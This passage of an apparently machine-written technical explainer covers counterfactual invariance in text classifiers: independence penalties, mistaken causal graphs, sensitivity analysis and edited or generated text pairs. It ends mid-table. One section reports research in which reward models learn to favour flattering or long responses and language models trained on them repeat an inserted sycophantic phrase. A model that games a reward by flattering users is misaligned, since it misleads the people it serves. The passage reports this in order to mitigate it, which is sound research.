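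Each example in the MNLI dataset contains two sentences, and the model predicts whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and their contradictions often contained words such as "not". Veitch and colleagues divided the examples into six groups by label and presence of negation and measured accuracy in the worst group. The marginal penalty did not improve this accuracy, but the conditional penalty improved it greatly while slightly lowering overall accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model returned the same label for every example, which made it perfectly invariant but reduced its accuracy in the worst group to zero.

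### How the objection and the experiments can both be right

Veitch and colleagues conclude that enforcing the signature "does a good job of enforcing counterfactual invariance in practice". Responding to this line of research, Fawkes and Evans argue that independences give little assurance about the degree of invariance, since no set of them limits the flip rate. The two claims are compatible because Fawkes and Evans consider every causal model in which the independences hold, whereas the experiments cover models trained with one procedure on a few datasets.

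In the altered-words data, a classifier can meet the penalty by ignoring the suffix or by making flips that cancel out. Suppose a classifier returned "positive" whenever exactly one of two conditions held: the review has the first suffix, or it has an even number of letters, not counting the suffixes. If even and odd counts are equally common for each star rating and suffix, this classifier satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, yet its prediction flips on every review when the suffix is changed. However, it would be useless for predicting stars, so training would not favor it.

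Accuracy limits the flip rate more generally in the anti-causal direction. If the attribute does not affect the label, the correct label is the same for both potential texts, so when a model with two outputs flips, one of its answers must be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong for 10 per cent of the texts in every combination of label and attribute. If the label is a valid adjustment set, these are also its error rates on the potential texts, so at most 20 per cent of its outputs can flip. This bound doesn't contradict the proof by Fawkes and Evans, because it relies on the error rates as well as the independences. The argument fails in the causal direction, where changing the text can change the correct label.

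A limit of 20 per cent is still far from invariance. Counting flips gave the much lower figure of 1.4 per cent, which the MMD alone could not have provided. For the natural reviews, the adjective swaps show that the penalty reduced one kind of sensitivity, but a review of a product the customer disliked would differ in more than its adjectives. The MNLI experiment measured accuracy in groups and did not count flips.

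### Independence penalties in reward models

More recent research applies the same penalties to reward models, which developers train to predict which of two responses people prefer and then use to train a language model. A reward model can learn to favour long or flattering responses if these were common among the preferred ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add an MMD penalty to discourage this. For response length, they sort responses into bins by length and compare every pair of bins. They call the independence that the penalty encourages "merely a necessary condition" for counterfactual invariance and hope it will guide the model towards an invariant solution.

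They tested an unconditional penalty and a conditional one, applied separately to the preferred and the rejected responses. In one experiment with Llama-3 8B, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80 per cent of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20 per cent. They then trained language models with the resulting reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 93 per cent of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 20 per cent with the conditional one. This measure is lenient because it excludes a prompt if even one of its 50 responses lacks the phrase.

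Wang and colleagues' causal graph implies the unconditional independence, yet the conditional penalty worked better here. The way they built the data may explain this. They placed the phrase according to which response was preferred, so 80 per cent of the responses with the phrase were preferred. A reward model that scored only the answer, regardless of the phrase, would still give these responses higher rewards on average. The unconditional penalty penalises such a model, but the conditional one does not.

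Neither the conditional nor the unconditional penalty was better on every measure. In a sentiment task with IMDB film reviews, the training data linked positive reviews to a concept such as music. When the concept was music, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74 to 56 per cent, not far above guessing. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88 per cent. On a benchmark of discrimination, both penalties lowered the average score, but the conditional one increased the gender effect from 0.18 to 0.26 in prompts that only hinted at a person's demographics.

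Other methods have the same aim but don't use MMD. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part, and uses adversarial training to remove information about the reward from the non-causal part. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* describes how Choi and colleagues (2026) train reward models under demographic parity, equalized odds or counterfactual fairness constraints. The paper's own method compares a language model's responses to matched pairs of prompts, so it doesn't need a signature or a choice between the marginal and conditional versions.

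## What happens when the assumed causal graph is wrong?

An analyst who assumes the wrong causal graph may run the wrong independence test. An invariant model can then fail, or a model that the right test would have caught can pass. Four errors about the graph are easy to make with text, and each can have either effect.

### The wrong direction between text and label

Suppose that reviewers' verdicts influence what they write, so the data are anti-causal. Because of how a website selected its films, 70 per cent of the verdicts on horror films (Z = 1) are favourable, against 30 per cent for comedies (Z = 0). A classifier detects the verdict from wording that genre does not affect. In both genres it returns "positive" for 90 per cent of favourable reviews and 10 per cent of unfavourable ones. Its flip rate is zero, but its overall positive rates are

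- horror: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66
- comedy: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

An analyst who wrongly assumes that the text influences the label, with confounding but no selection, will test whether f(X) ⊥ Z. The invariant classifier will fail this test with a gap of 32 points, but it would show no gap on the correct test, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

A developer might respond by forcing the two rates together. One way is to detect the genre from the text, turn 24 per cent of the positive outputs for horror films into negative ones, and turn 24 per cent of the negative outputs for comedies into positive ones:

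| | Horror, before | Comedy, before | Horror, after | Comedy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rate, all reviews | 66% | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| Positive rate, favourable reviews | 90% | 90% | 68% | 92% |
| Positive rate, unfavourable reviews | 10% | 10% | 8% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |

The new model passes the marginal test, but its error rates now depend on the genre, and changing the genre would flip its output for 24 per cent of reviewers. Because the assumed graph was wrong, the test wrongly rejected the original model and then accepted the repaired one despite its dependence on genre.

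Requiring both independences to be on the safe side does not work either. If a classifier has the same error rates in both genres, the gap between its overall rates is

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in the share of favourable verdicts),

which here is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. When genre and verdict are associated, the gap is zero only if the classifier returns "positive" equally often for favourable and unfavourable reviews, which makes it useless. Veitch and colleagues accordingly describe the two conditions as generally incompatible.

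### Confounding mistaken for selection

Confusing confounding with selection is harmless in anti-causal data, because the same test applies to both, but it matters in the causal direction. In the earlier example of confounded product reviews, the model that looks for practical details is invariant. An analyst who assumes selection will compare reviews with the same votes, and the model will fail this test because its rates among helpful reviews are 56 per cent for positive ones and 83 per cent for negative ones.

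A developer could close this gap by changing one in three of the model's "helpful" predictions for negative reviews to "not helpful". The altered model passes the conditional test, but changing the sentiment now flips its output for a third of the reviews with details, or a sixth of all reviews. It would fail the marginal test, because it predicts "helpful" for 50 per cent of positive reviews and 33 per cent of negative ones.

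The reverse mistake also produces a false alarm, because in the earlier dataset with selection the same model's overall rates differed by 20 points.

### An omitted common cause of the attribute and the text

Feder and colleagues imagine an online forum where each post has a male icon by default and only experienced users change it. Suppose a looser version in which experienced users write 80 per cent of the posts with a female icon and 20 per cent of those with a male icon. Experienced users write about technical subjects and newcomers about personal ones. A classifier reads only the topic and marks technical posts as "useful".

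If the icon has no effect on what people write about, the classifier's flip rate is zero. Yet it returns "useful" for 80 per cent of posts with a female icon and 20 per cent of other posts. An analyst whose graph leaves out experience would conclude that the model is not invariant and that, by the usual lower limit, at least 60 per cent of its outputs flip. Comparing posts within each level of experience would show no gap.

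Omitting a common cause can also give false assurance, as in the restaurant example where differences between cities hid a 30-point effect of cuisine.

### An omitted effect of the attribute on the text

Now suppose the analyst adds the topic to the graph, assumes the icon does not affect the topic, and compares only posts on the same topic. The classifier passes because it treats all posts on one topic alike.

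But the icon might affect the topic. Users with a female icon might keep to technical subjects because their personal posts attract harassment. If that explains the whole difference in topics, and icons are otherwise effectively random, changing the icon would flip at least 60 per cent of outputs. Comparing posts within topics removes the effect that the test should detect. A stress test that changes the icon but keeps the topic fixed would also miss it.

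Conditioning on something the attribute affects can also make an invariant model fail. Suppose half of the users are enthusiastic, icons are random, and a post is long if its author is enthusiastic or has a female icon. A classifier that detects only enthusiasm is invariant to the icon. But among long posts, it returns "positive" for half of those with a female icon and all of those with a male icon, because a long post with a male icon can only come from an enthusiast.

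### Does the label cause the text?

For many language tasks, people disagree about the direction of the arrow between text and label. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" and cites, among others, Jin and colleagues (2021), who examine what causal and anti-causal learning imply for language processing. The task settles the direction in some cases, such as translation and summarisation. In others, the writer may have had the label in mind, which makes the text an effect of the label, or an annotator may have had to read the text to determine the label, whatever the writer intended.

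Sentiment analysis can fit either description. If the label is the reviewer's own star rating, it records an opinion that probably shaped the text. If an annotator read the review and chose "positive" or "negative", the text influenced the label. The graph can also contain both arrows, one from the reviewer's opinion to the text and one from the text to the annotator's label.

If the graph has both arrows, neither standard test works. Suppose the classifier with rates of 66 and 34 per cent is tested on a dataset that contains only annotators' labels. The annotators misjudge 10 per cent of favourable reviews and 10 per cent of unfavourable ones, independently of the classifier's errors. Among reviews they labelled favourable, the classifier returns "positive" for 86 per cent of horror reviews and 74 per cent of comedy reviews. It is still invariant, but it fails the marginal test by 32 points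 and the conditional test by about 13. The analyst would have to condition on the reviewer's own verdict, which the dataset does not contain.

The direction of causation can also be unclear in medical records. Feder and colleagues treat the physician's diagnosis as a cause of the text. If a clerk assigned the diagnosis code after reading the finished record, the label would be an effect of the text. Two datasets for the same task can therefore need different tests, depending on who supplied the labels and when.

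### Why no single independence suits every dataset

A developer who is unsure of the graph might hope for one independence that is always safe to enforce. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that none exists for the graphs they study. Their goal is a predictor whose error stays the same when the association between attribute and label changes, which is related to counterfactual invariance but not identical to it. They derive the independences that the input's relevant features must satisfy:

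| Source of the association between attribute and label | Features influence the label | Label influences the features |
|---|---|---|
| No association | Overall and given the label | Overall and given the label |
| The label influences the attribute | Given the label | Given the label |
| Common cause | Overall | Given the label |
| Selection | Given the label | Given the label |

The theorem concerns the middle column, where no single condition applies to every row. Independence given the label applies to every row of the right-hand column, so someone who could establish that the data are anti-causal would not need to know where the association came from, at least within this family of graphs.

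In toxicity classification, the appropriate independence condition depends on the causal direction between text and label. Kaur and colleagues expect a common cause to link the demographic groups mentioned in online comments with the toxicity labels. For this case, the table lists unconditional independence if the text influences the label, as it does when annotators read finished comments, and independence given the label if the label stands for a hostility that the commenter already felt.

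If the data come from several sources and the relevant features are distributed differently across them, only comparisons within each source remain valid. This can happen, for example, when one website has more experienced writers than another.

In one experiment, the researchers classified photographs of toys into five categories. The attribute was the lighting, which they had linked to the category with a correlation of 0.9 in one training set and 0.95 in the other. The test set had no such link. They trained an image network with MMD penalties for different independences:

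| Independence between output and lighting | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| None enforced | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each training set | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and training set | 85.4% |

The last row shows the independence that the graph implies, because the category influenced the lighting and the training sets showed different toys. Even the mismatched penalties worked better than no penalty. But when the researchers increased the weight of one mismatched penalty, accuracy fell below 40 per cent, whereas with the right penalty it stayed about the same. In another experiment, with both lighting and camera angle as attributes, swapping their roles in the graph lowered accuracy from 69.6 to 65.1 per cent.

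These results show that assuming the wrong graph can reduce accuracy on images, but the researchers did not count flips. They also chose their settings with validation data that resembled the test set, which a developer preparing for an unknown shift would not have. The BERT experiments of Veitch and colleagues show the effect of mismatched penalties on text more clearly.

### Can data reveal the right graph?

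We can use data to rule out a graph if the data violate an independence that the graph implies, but not to choose between graphs that imply the same independences, which statisticians call Markov equivalent.

The forum posts, for example, could fit either of two graphs. In the first, experience affects the icon and the topic, and the topic determines the output. In the second, the icon affects the topic, which again determines the output. If nobody recorded experience, both graphs imply the same single independence among the recorded variables, between icon and output given the topic. Both can also produce the same rates of 80 and 20 per cent. Yet the flip rate is zero under the first graph and at least 60 per cent under the second.

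A graph with an arrow between every pair of recorded variables implies no independences, so it fits any data and no test can contradict it.

Hidden variables make graphs harder to interpret. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, consider a system in which Z affects X, X affects Y, and a hidden variable affects both X and Y. One of the two standard ways to draw the graph without the hidden variable is to add a double-headed arrow between X and Y to represent the hidden cause. The other is to add an arrow from Z to Y instead. The two graphs imply the same independences, but an analyst who took the second graph's arrows literally would report a direct effect of Z on Y that does not exist in the original system. Borriero and colleagues also prove that the second graph's description of Y is not stable across experimental settings.

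Associations between single words and labels are no better a guide. In Eisenstein's example, reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive label even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the label. Conversely, when negation and adjectives are evenly balanced, neither "was not" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, although changing either could reverse the label. He concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the language and the task.

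Data from several sources can sometimes help. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure for the case where features influence the label, every attribute is on record, all the attributes associated with the label have the same kind of link to it, and the relevant features have the same distribution in every source:

1. If the label is independent of the source given these attributes, the link is selection.
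2. If not, and the input is independent of the source given the attributes and the label, the label influences the attributes.
3. Otherwise, the link is a common cause.

If the distribution of relevant features may differ between sources, the procedure fails and a person has to specify the type of link. According to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), knowledge of a particular task or dataset sometimes narrows the possibilities enough to recover some causal properties from observational data.

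For text, much of that knowledge comes from records of how people built the dataset. Annotation instructions show whether people wrote texts to fit labels or labelled finished texts. Timestamps show whether votes came after a review, and inclusion rules show how texts were selected. None of these records would show whether a female icon changes what users write about.

### How wrong would the graph have to be?

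Sensitivity analysis measures how far an assumption can fail before the conclusion changes. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues apply it to predictors that are supposed to be counterfactually fair. They trace the approach back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

Their first example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. The assumed graph has arrows from race to both predictors and from earlier grades to test scores, with independent noise terms. The researchers proceed as follows:

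1. Fit the equations of this causal model and train a predictor that uses only the estimated noise terms. Race does not affect these terms in the model, so the predictor is fair if the model is right.
2. Fit a second causal model whose noise terms have a correlation p, to represent a hidden common cause of earlier grades and test scores.
3. Use the second model to calculate each student's grades and scores had their race been different.
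4. Run the predictor on these values and average the squared changes in its output.

The data do not determine p, so the researchers repeat the calculation for a range of values. Experts can then judge whether a correlation large enough to cause unacceptable unfairness is plausible. When there are several possible hidden causes, the worst case may not have every correlation at its limit, so the researchers search for it numerically. They did this for a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

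In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise came from a small misspecification of the model and the second from numerical instability, so the shape of the curve may be weak evidence about confounding. Two ordinary predictors had higher unfairness scores throughout, but these scores are not directly comparable because they measured how far the predictions were from those of the fair predictor, not how much they changed when race changed.

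The analysis also keeps the arrows fixed, so it covers only one kind of graph error. It assumes additive noise, which determines each student's counterfactual values once p is chosen, so it leaves out uncertainty about couplings.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, use a more general method. They measure counterfactual unfairness for a binary attribute by the flip rate. The analyst supplies a graph, the observed data and a limit on how far an assumption may be violated, and a program searches for the lowest and highest flip rates among the causal models consistent with these inputs. Because the variables are discrete, the program can represent every such model by the proportions of its response functions. The bounds are valid even if the program stops before finding the exact optimum.

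Their main experiments apply the method to parity measures, not to the flip rate. They checked 14 datasets common in fairness research for three problems: labels that only approximate the outcome of interest, selection bias in the sample, and the organisation's own policies affecting the outcome. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60 per cent had all three. For a predictor trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, they assumed that up to 5 per cent of labels could be wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population could be missing. The upper limit on the true violation then reached the measure's maximum.

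Demographic parity was more robust than measures that depend on the label. But an analyst with anti-causal data needs the conditional test, which checks equalized odds and so depends on the label. Errors in the labels can undermine this test, as they did with the annotators.

Assumptions can also make the limits look tighter than they should. In a dataset on reoffending, removing one arrow from the graph was enough to determine the false negative rate exactly. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an "assumption-lite analysis" and adding assumptions afterwards, so that analysts can see which ones the result depends on.

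Suppose a text model with two outputs is invariant, and an omitted common cause, such as a hidden topic, accounts for the whole gap between its positive rates. Within each topic the rates are equal, so the gap can arise only because the topics occur in different proportions. It therefore can't exceed the total variation distance between the two topic distributions. On the forum, a hidden topic could explain a 60-point gap only if the topic distributions differed by at least 60 points.

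### Reporting a verdict under several graphs

When more than one graph is plausible, the analyst can report the result under each. Take the classifier from the first example again, with positive rates of 66 and 34 per cent overall but equal rates among reviews with the same verdict. Ignoring sampling error, the results are:

| Assumed graph | Required independence | Result | Possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
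| Verdict influences text; selection or a common cause links genre and verdict | Given the verdict | Passes | 0–20% |
| Text influences label; a common cause links genre and label | Overall | Fails | 32–100% |
| Genre influences verdict, which influences text | Overall | Fails | 32–100% |
| Verdict influences text; an unrecorded topic influences genre and text | None among the recorded variables | No test | 0–100% |

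The third row includes output changes that occur because a different genre would have changed the reviewer's verdict. If the definition holds the verdict fixed, as Feder and colleagues' does, the first row's independence condition applies and the range is again 0 to 20 per cent. The analyst therefore has to report the definition along with the graph.

Combining the rows into one range of 0 to 100 per cent would hide what the disagreement is about. The ranges in the first two rows don't overlap, so finding out whether the labels came from reviewers or annotators could completely change the verdict.

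A model that fails the required test under every plausible graph is not invariant, whichever of those graphs is right. Running several tests does not raise the false-alarm rate for this conclusion. If the model is invariant and one of the graphs is right, the model has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing the test for that graph, and so at most a 5 per cent chance of failing all the tests.

The fourth graph implies nothing testable, so the analyst cannot reach such a verdict, but can still work out how much the hidden topic would have to vary between genres for a classifier to be invariant. Suppose another classifier returns "positive" for 95 per cent of favourable horror reviews and 80 per cent of favourable comedy reviews. Under the fourth graph, it could be invariant only if the mix of topics in favourable reviews differed between the genres by at least 15 percentage points. Someone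 who knows the website may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

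## Can edited or generated text pairs replace the missing counterfactuals?

Text pairs show how a model responds to a particular edit. They can replace the missing counterfactuals only if the model gives the same output for each edited text as for the text the writer would have produced. Whether it does depends on the coupling, which is how actual texts are matched to their counterfactuals. Anyone who makes pairs chooses a coupling, often without noticing.

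### Every edit assumes something about the writer

Take the two-word review "good comedy" and the classifier that reads only the tone word. To make a matching review of a horror film, an editor has to decide what happens to "good":

| Editing rule | Counterpart of "good comedy" | Assumption about reviewers | Flip rate on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the genre word only | good horror | They like every film or none | 0% |
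| Swap both words | bad horror | They like one genre only | 100% |
| Swap the genre word and draw a new tone at random | good horror or bad horror | Their opinions of the two genres are unrelated | 50% |

All three assumptions fit the same reviews. A human editor or a language model told to "change only the genre" will probably follow the first rule, which amounts to assuming world A, where genre has no effect on tone.

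Edited pairs can also make an invariant model look as if it isn't invariant. In world B, where everyone likes only one genre, the classifier that detects comedy fans is invariant, but swapping the genre word flips its output every time.

An edit doesn't have to reproduce the missing text word for word. It only has to lead the model to the same output, so the error has a simple limit:

|true flip rate − flip rate on the pairs| ≤ P(f(edited text) ≠ f(true counterpart)).

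If the model's outputs on the edited text and the true counterpart differ for 3 per cent of reviews, and editing changes the output for 2 per cent, then the true counterpart would change it for at most 5 per cent. But nobody can measure that 3 per cent without the true counterparts.

### When a test on pairs answers the practical question

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 reviews at random, swaps a word in each and finds that the model's output never changes. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that the swap changes the output for at most about 0.3 per cent of reviews from that source. This limit is far more precise than those from most randomised experiments, but it applies only to that swap and to texts like those in the sample.

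Sometimes an edited pair is all the developer needs. If a hospital's software inserts "male" or "female" into a fixed prompt, swapping the word produces exactly the prompt the model would have received if the recorded sex had been different. The same applies to a website heading that shows the genre and affects nothing else.

A recruiter who swaps the names on cover letters learns whether the model reacts to names, but not how it would score the letters the same applicants would have written if their gender had been different.

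Pairs are also useful for finding shortcuts. In MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Veitch and colleagues also used, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. This doesn't show that a model trained on the data relies on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for such reliance in four steps:

1. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short piece of code that detects it.
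2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label, and a further test keeps those that seem to mislead the classifier when the label is different.
3. A language model removes the pattern from a text with as small an edit as possible. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is the same.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the edits lower the classifier's average probability for the associated label.

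On MNLI, the method confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, a related model. On sentiment data, it found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. Because the test uses an average, opposite changes could cancel out. But a confirmed pattern is good evidence that the classifier uses something it should ignore, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

### When the editor guesses who wrote the text

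Developers also train on pairs. In counterfactual data augmentation, they add an edited copy of each text, with the same label, to the training data so that the model learns to ignore whatever the edit changed. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that this can fail if the editor guesses the most likely circumstances behind each text. The paper calls such an editor, human or machine, a context-guessing machine.

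In their example, a model predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends only on the review's content. The attribute is whether the reviewer likes the product. Ninety per cent of reviewers are straightforward and write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The other 10 per cent are sarcastic and write in a positive tone if they dislike the product and a neutral tone if they like it. Half of each group like the product.

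Given a positive review, the editor predicts that the reviewer likes the product, which is correct 90 per cent of the time. It therefore always adds a negative version and never the neutral version that a sarcastic reviewer would have written. The trained model may then treat positive and negative reviews alike but neutral ones differently.

This requires neutral reviews to be missing from the training data. Only sarcastic reviewers who like the product write them, so the editor would guess their circumstances correctly and add a positive version, which would close the gap. But with a third kind of reviewer, the method can fail even if every kind of review is in the data:

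| Reviewer | Share | Tone if they like the product | Tone if they dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 70% | Positive | Negative |
| Reserved | 20% | Mildly positive | Neutral |
| Sarcastic | 10% | Neutral | Positive |

Two thirds of neutral reviews now come from reserved people who dislike the product, so the editor pairs neutral reviews with mildly positive ones. It still pairs positive reviews with negative ones. A classifier that returns "helpful" for positive and negative reviews and "not helpful" for the rest gives the same output for both texts in every pair, but its true flip rate is 10 per cent because its output changes for every sarcastic reviewer.

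Mouli and colleagues point out that the definition of counterfactual invariance covers all possible circumstances, not just the most likely. An editor could include less likely ones by sometimes treating a positive review as sarcastic, but would need to know how sarcastic people would have written about a product they liked, which is part of the text equation that nobody has.

### An edit also changes the wording

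A medical case description can convey that a patient is female with the word "female", a pronoun or a name, and the model may respond differently to each. *Compared to What?* therefore calls every edit to the patient's gender a compound treatment. Epidemiologists use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. If this assumption fails, the effect of patient gender on the output depends on the wording.

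The researchers therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that should preserve the meaning. They make sure both change the same share of tokens (words or parts of words), because larger edits cause more flips. In one of their tests, increasing the share of paraphrased tokens from 5 to 60 per cent raised the flip rate from 6 to 14 per cent.

They applied this to 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, after removing questions where gender was clinically relevant. They tested two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model:

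| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

For the smaller model, the data do not establish whether gender matters more than wording, since a p-value of 0.27 here is compatible with both no difference and an excess of about three percentage points. For the larger model, the gender swap had a small effect beyond that of the paraphrase.

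The researchers also repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had concluded that changes in patients' gender and writing style affected models' treatment advice. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions about care, five measures and two models. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 showed a larger effect than the paraphrase. All 5 involved the smaller model and a "colorful" style with exclamations and words such as "really", and none involved gender.

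The method can detect an effect when there is one. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed 87 and 96 per cent of their answers. In Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, the model had to choose between "professor" and "nurse", and changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. In the larger model, however, the swap caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than the paraphrase, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of 0.5 to change its answer. Counting only label flips can therefore miss a consistent bias in the scores.

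A paraphrase baseline shows whether a model is especially sensitive to gender, but not whether it is counterfactually invariant. If a model's answer depends on any small change in wording, and patients of another gender would have worded their questions differently, the model is not invariant, even if the gender swap and the paraphrase flip its answers equally often. Equal flip rates also don't show that the two edits have the same effect. The edits could flip answers for different patients, or one could push answers in a consistent direction while the other pushes them at random.

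The baseline has its own weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes a real gender effect harder to detect. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 case descriptions. Large edits were also hard to match. When an edit changed more than 20 per cent of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too little.

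### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a text may change more than it was asked to. If asked to make a response more negative, it might also correct spelling or add polite phrases. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much an attribute such as sentiment affects a reward model's score, and corrects for these side effects by rewriting each response twice.

Suppose a reward model gives a positive response a score of 5.0. A language model rewrites it as a negative response, which scores 4.6, then rewrites that version as a positive one, which scores 5.4. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that positive sentiment adds 0.4 points, but only the rewrite has the rewriter's polish. Comparing the two rewrites, which both have that polish, gives an effect of 0.8 points.

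The correction works if the side effects raise or lower both scores by the same amount. It fails if, for example, the rewriter adds an apology whenever it makes a text negative, because the apology's effect then remains in the difference between the scores. Reber and colleagues estimate an average effect, so even with perfect rewrites, score increases for some texts could cancel decreases for others.

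### When a language model wrote the original text

If a language model wrote the text, its random choices take the place of a person's unrecorded state of mind, and a researcher can hold them fixed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling from a list of probabilities. For each possible next token i with probability pᵢ, the program draws a random number Gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution and then chooses the token with the largest value of

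log pᵢ + Gᵢ.

This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. It also separates the model's calculations from its randomness, as a structural causal model requires. A researcher can then change the model or the prompt, keep every random number Gᵢ and generate the text again. If nobody saved these numbers, an algorithm can draw values that would have produced the observed text. Ravfogel and colleagues call this hindsight Gumbel sampling.

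However, other sampling methods give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. Suppose a language model completes "The film was" with one of three words:

| Film | good | fine | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Horror | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Instead of Gumbel noise, the program could draw one random number between 0 and 1 and divide that range among the words. For a comedy, a number below 0.5 would mean "good", one from 0.5 to 0.8 "fine" and a higher one "bad". The share of reviews in which the word changes with the genre depends on the method:

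| Randomness held fixed | Reviews whose word changes |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 37% |
| One random number, with the words in the order good, fine, bad | 60% |
| One random number, with the words in the order fine, good, bad | 30% |
| None | 71% |

The probabilities are the same in every row, so no collection of the program's reviews could show which row is right. Just listing the words in a different order changes the answer from 60 to 30 per cent. The differences can grow in a longer text, because each changed word affects the probabilities of the words after it.

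Someone who has the text and the probabilities, but not the program's sampling method or random numbers, has to assume a method. Gumbel noise is a reasonable choice for keeping the two texts similar, but their similarity is not evidence that the program would have written the second text.

Applying the method to human writing also requires assuming that a language model can stand in for the process that produced the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on generating counterfactual student writing, describes earlier work as using a model this way. The recovered noise then belongs to the model, not to the student. The paper uses this noise as an adjustable control over how closely a new text resembles the original. This is useful for generating examples, but we cannot learn from any setting of the control how similar a student's own alternative essay would have been to the original.

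The same choice arises when researchers edit a model's numerical representation of a text instead of the text. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) split the representation into two parts. The first contains the information a linear model could use to predict the attribute, and the second contains the rest. They keep the second part and replace the first with the average that a regression predicts for the other attribute value.

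In their causal model, each attribute value has its own noise term, so observing a text under one value leaves its counterpart partly random. A single shared noise term would determine the counterpart exactly, but they reject it because they see no justification for it in how people generate text. Separate noise terms are also an assumption. Using the average representation can also mislead, because a classifier may return "positive" for the average even if it would return "negative" for many of the representations averaged.

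### Benchmarks where the true counterpart is known

Researchers can test a method for making pairs by using it on data they generated themselves. Lemberger and Saillenfest created EEEC+, a set of template sentences about people's moods, in which they can change the person's gender or race and leave the rest alone. This lets them compare a classifier's output on their counterfactual representation with its output on the true counterpart. The share of cases where the two outputs differ is the error term in the inequality above, which nobody can measure for natural text.

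When researchers write the templates for a benchmark, they decide what else changes with the attribute. A good result shows that the method works when the attribute affects only the words in a template slot, but the method could still fail on reviews in which gender affects the topic and tone.

Outside text, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, tested whether generated pairs can at least rank models by bias. They trained an image generator based on a causal graph to show how a patient's chest X-ray would look if the patient were a different age or sex. They then increased the bias of disease classifiers in nine steps, for example by raising all female patients' scores by the same amount. Ideally, a measure of risk should rise at every step. Over three runs, the average error on the generated images rose at a mean of 8.66 steps, compared with 6.33 for the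 error on the original images.

This supports using generated pairs to compare models, but the absolute flip rates are harder to interpret. In one experiment, the classifier without added bias had a flip rate of 14.3 per cent. The classifier could really depend on age and sex, or the generator could have changed signs of disease as well. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and recommend using them alongside other checks.

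### Training a language model on prompt pairs

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* uses pairs to train a model that writes open-ended answers. To define the similar behaviour that the study requires, let H(Y) be the task-relevant content of an answer Y, meaning its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. For a pair of prompts x and x′ that differ only in a demographic description, the model should satisfy

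P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h.

This is an approximate form of interventional invariance, applied to one pair of prompts at a time. It compares distributions because the model samples its answers. If the model recommends seeing a doctor in half of its answers to each prompt, it meets the condition, whether or not the same random numbers would produce the same advice for both prompts. Equal chances may be all that a user can reasonably expect from such a model. But the definition is not at the third level of the causal hierarchy, even though the researchers have both prompts.

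They built 2,582 pairs from public collections of user requests, health questions and facts about well-known people. One language model found the person in each prompt and either replaced an existing description or added a short one, such as "black" or "white". Another checked the pairs and labelled them according to a policy developed with domain experts:

| Label | Pairs | Example |
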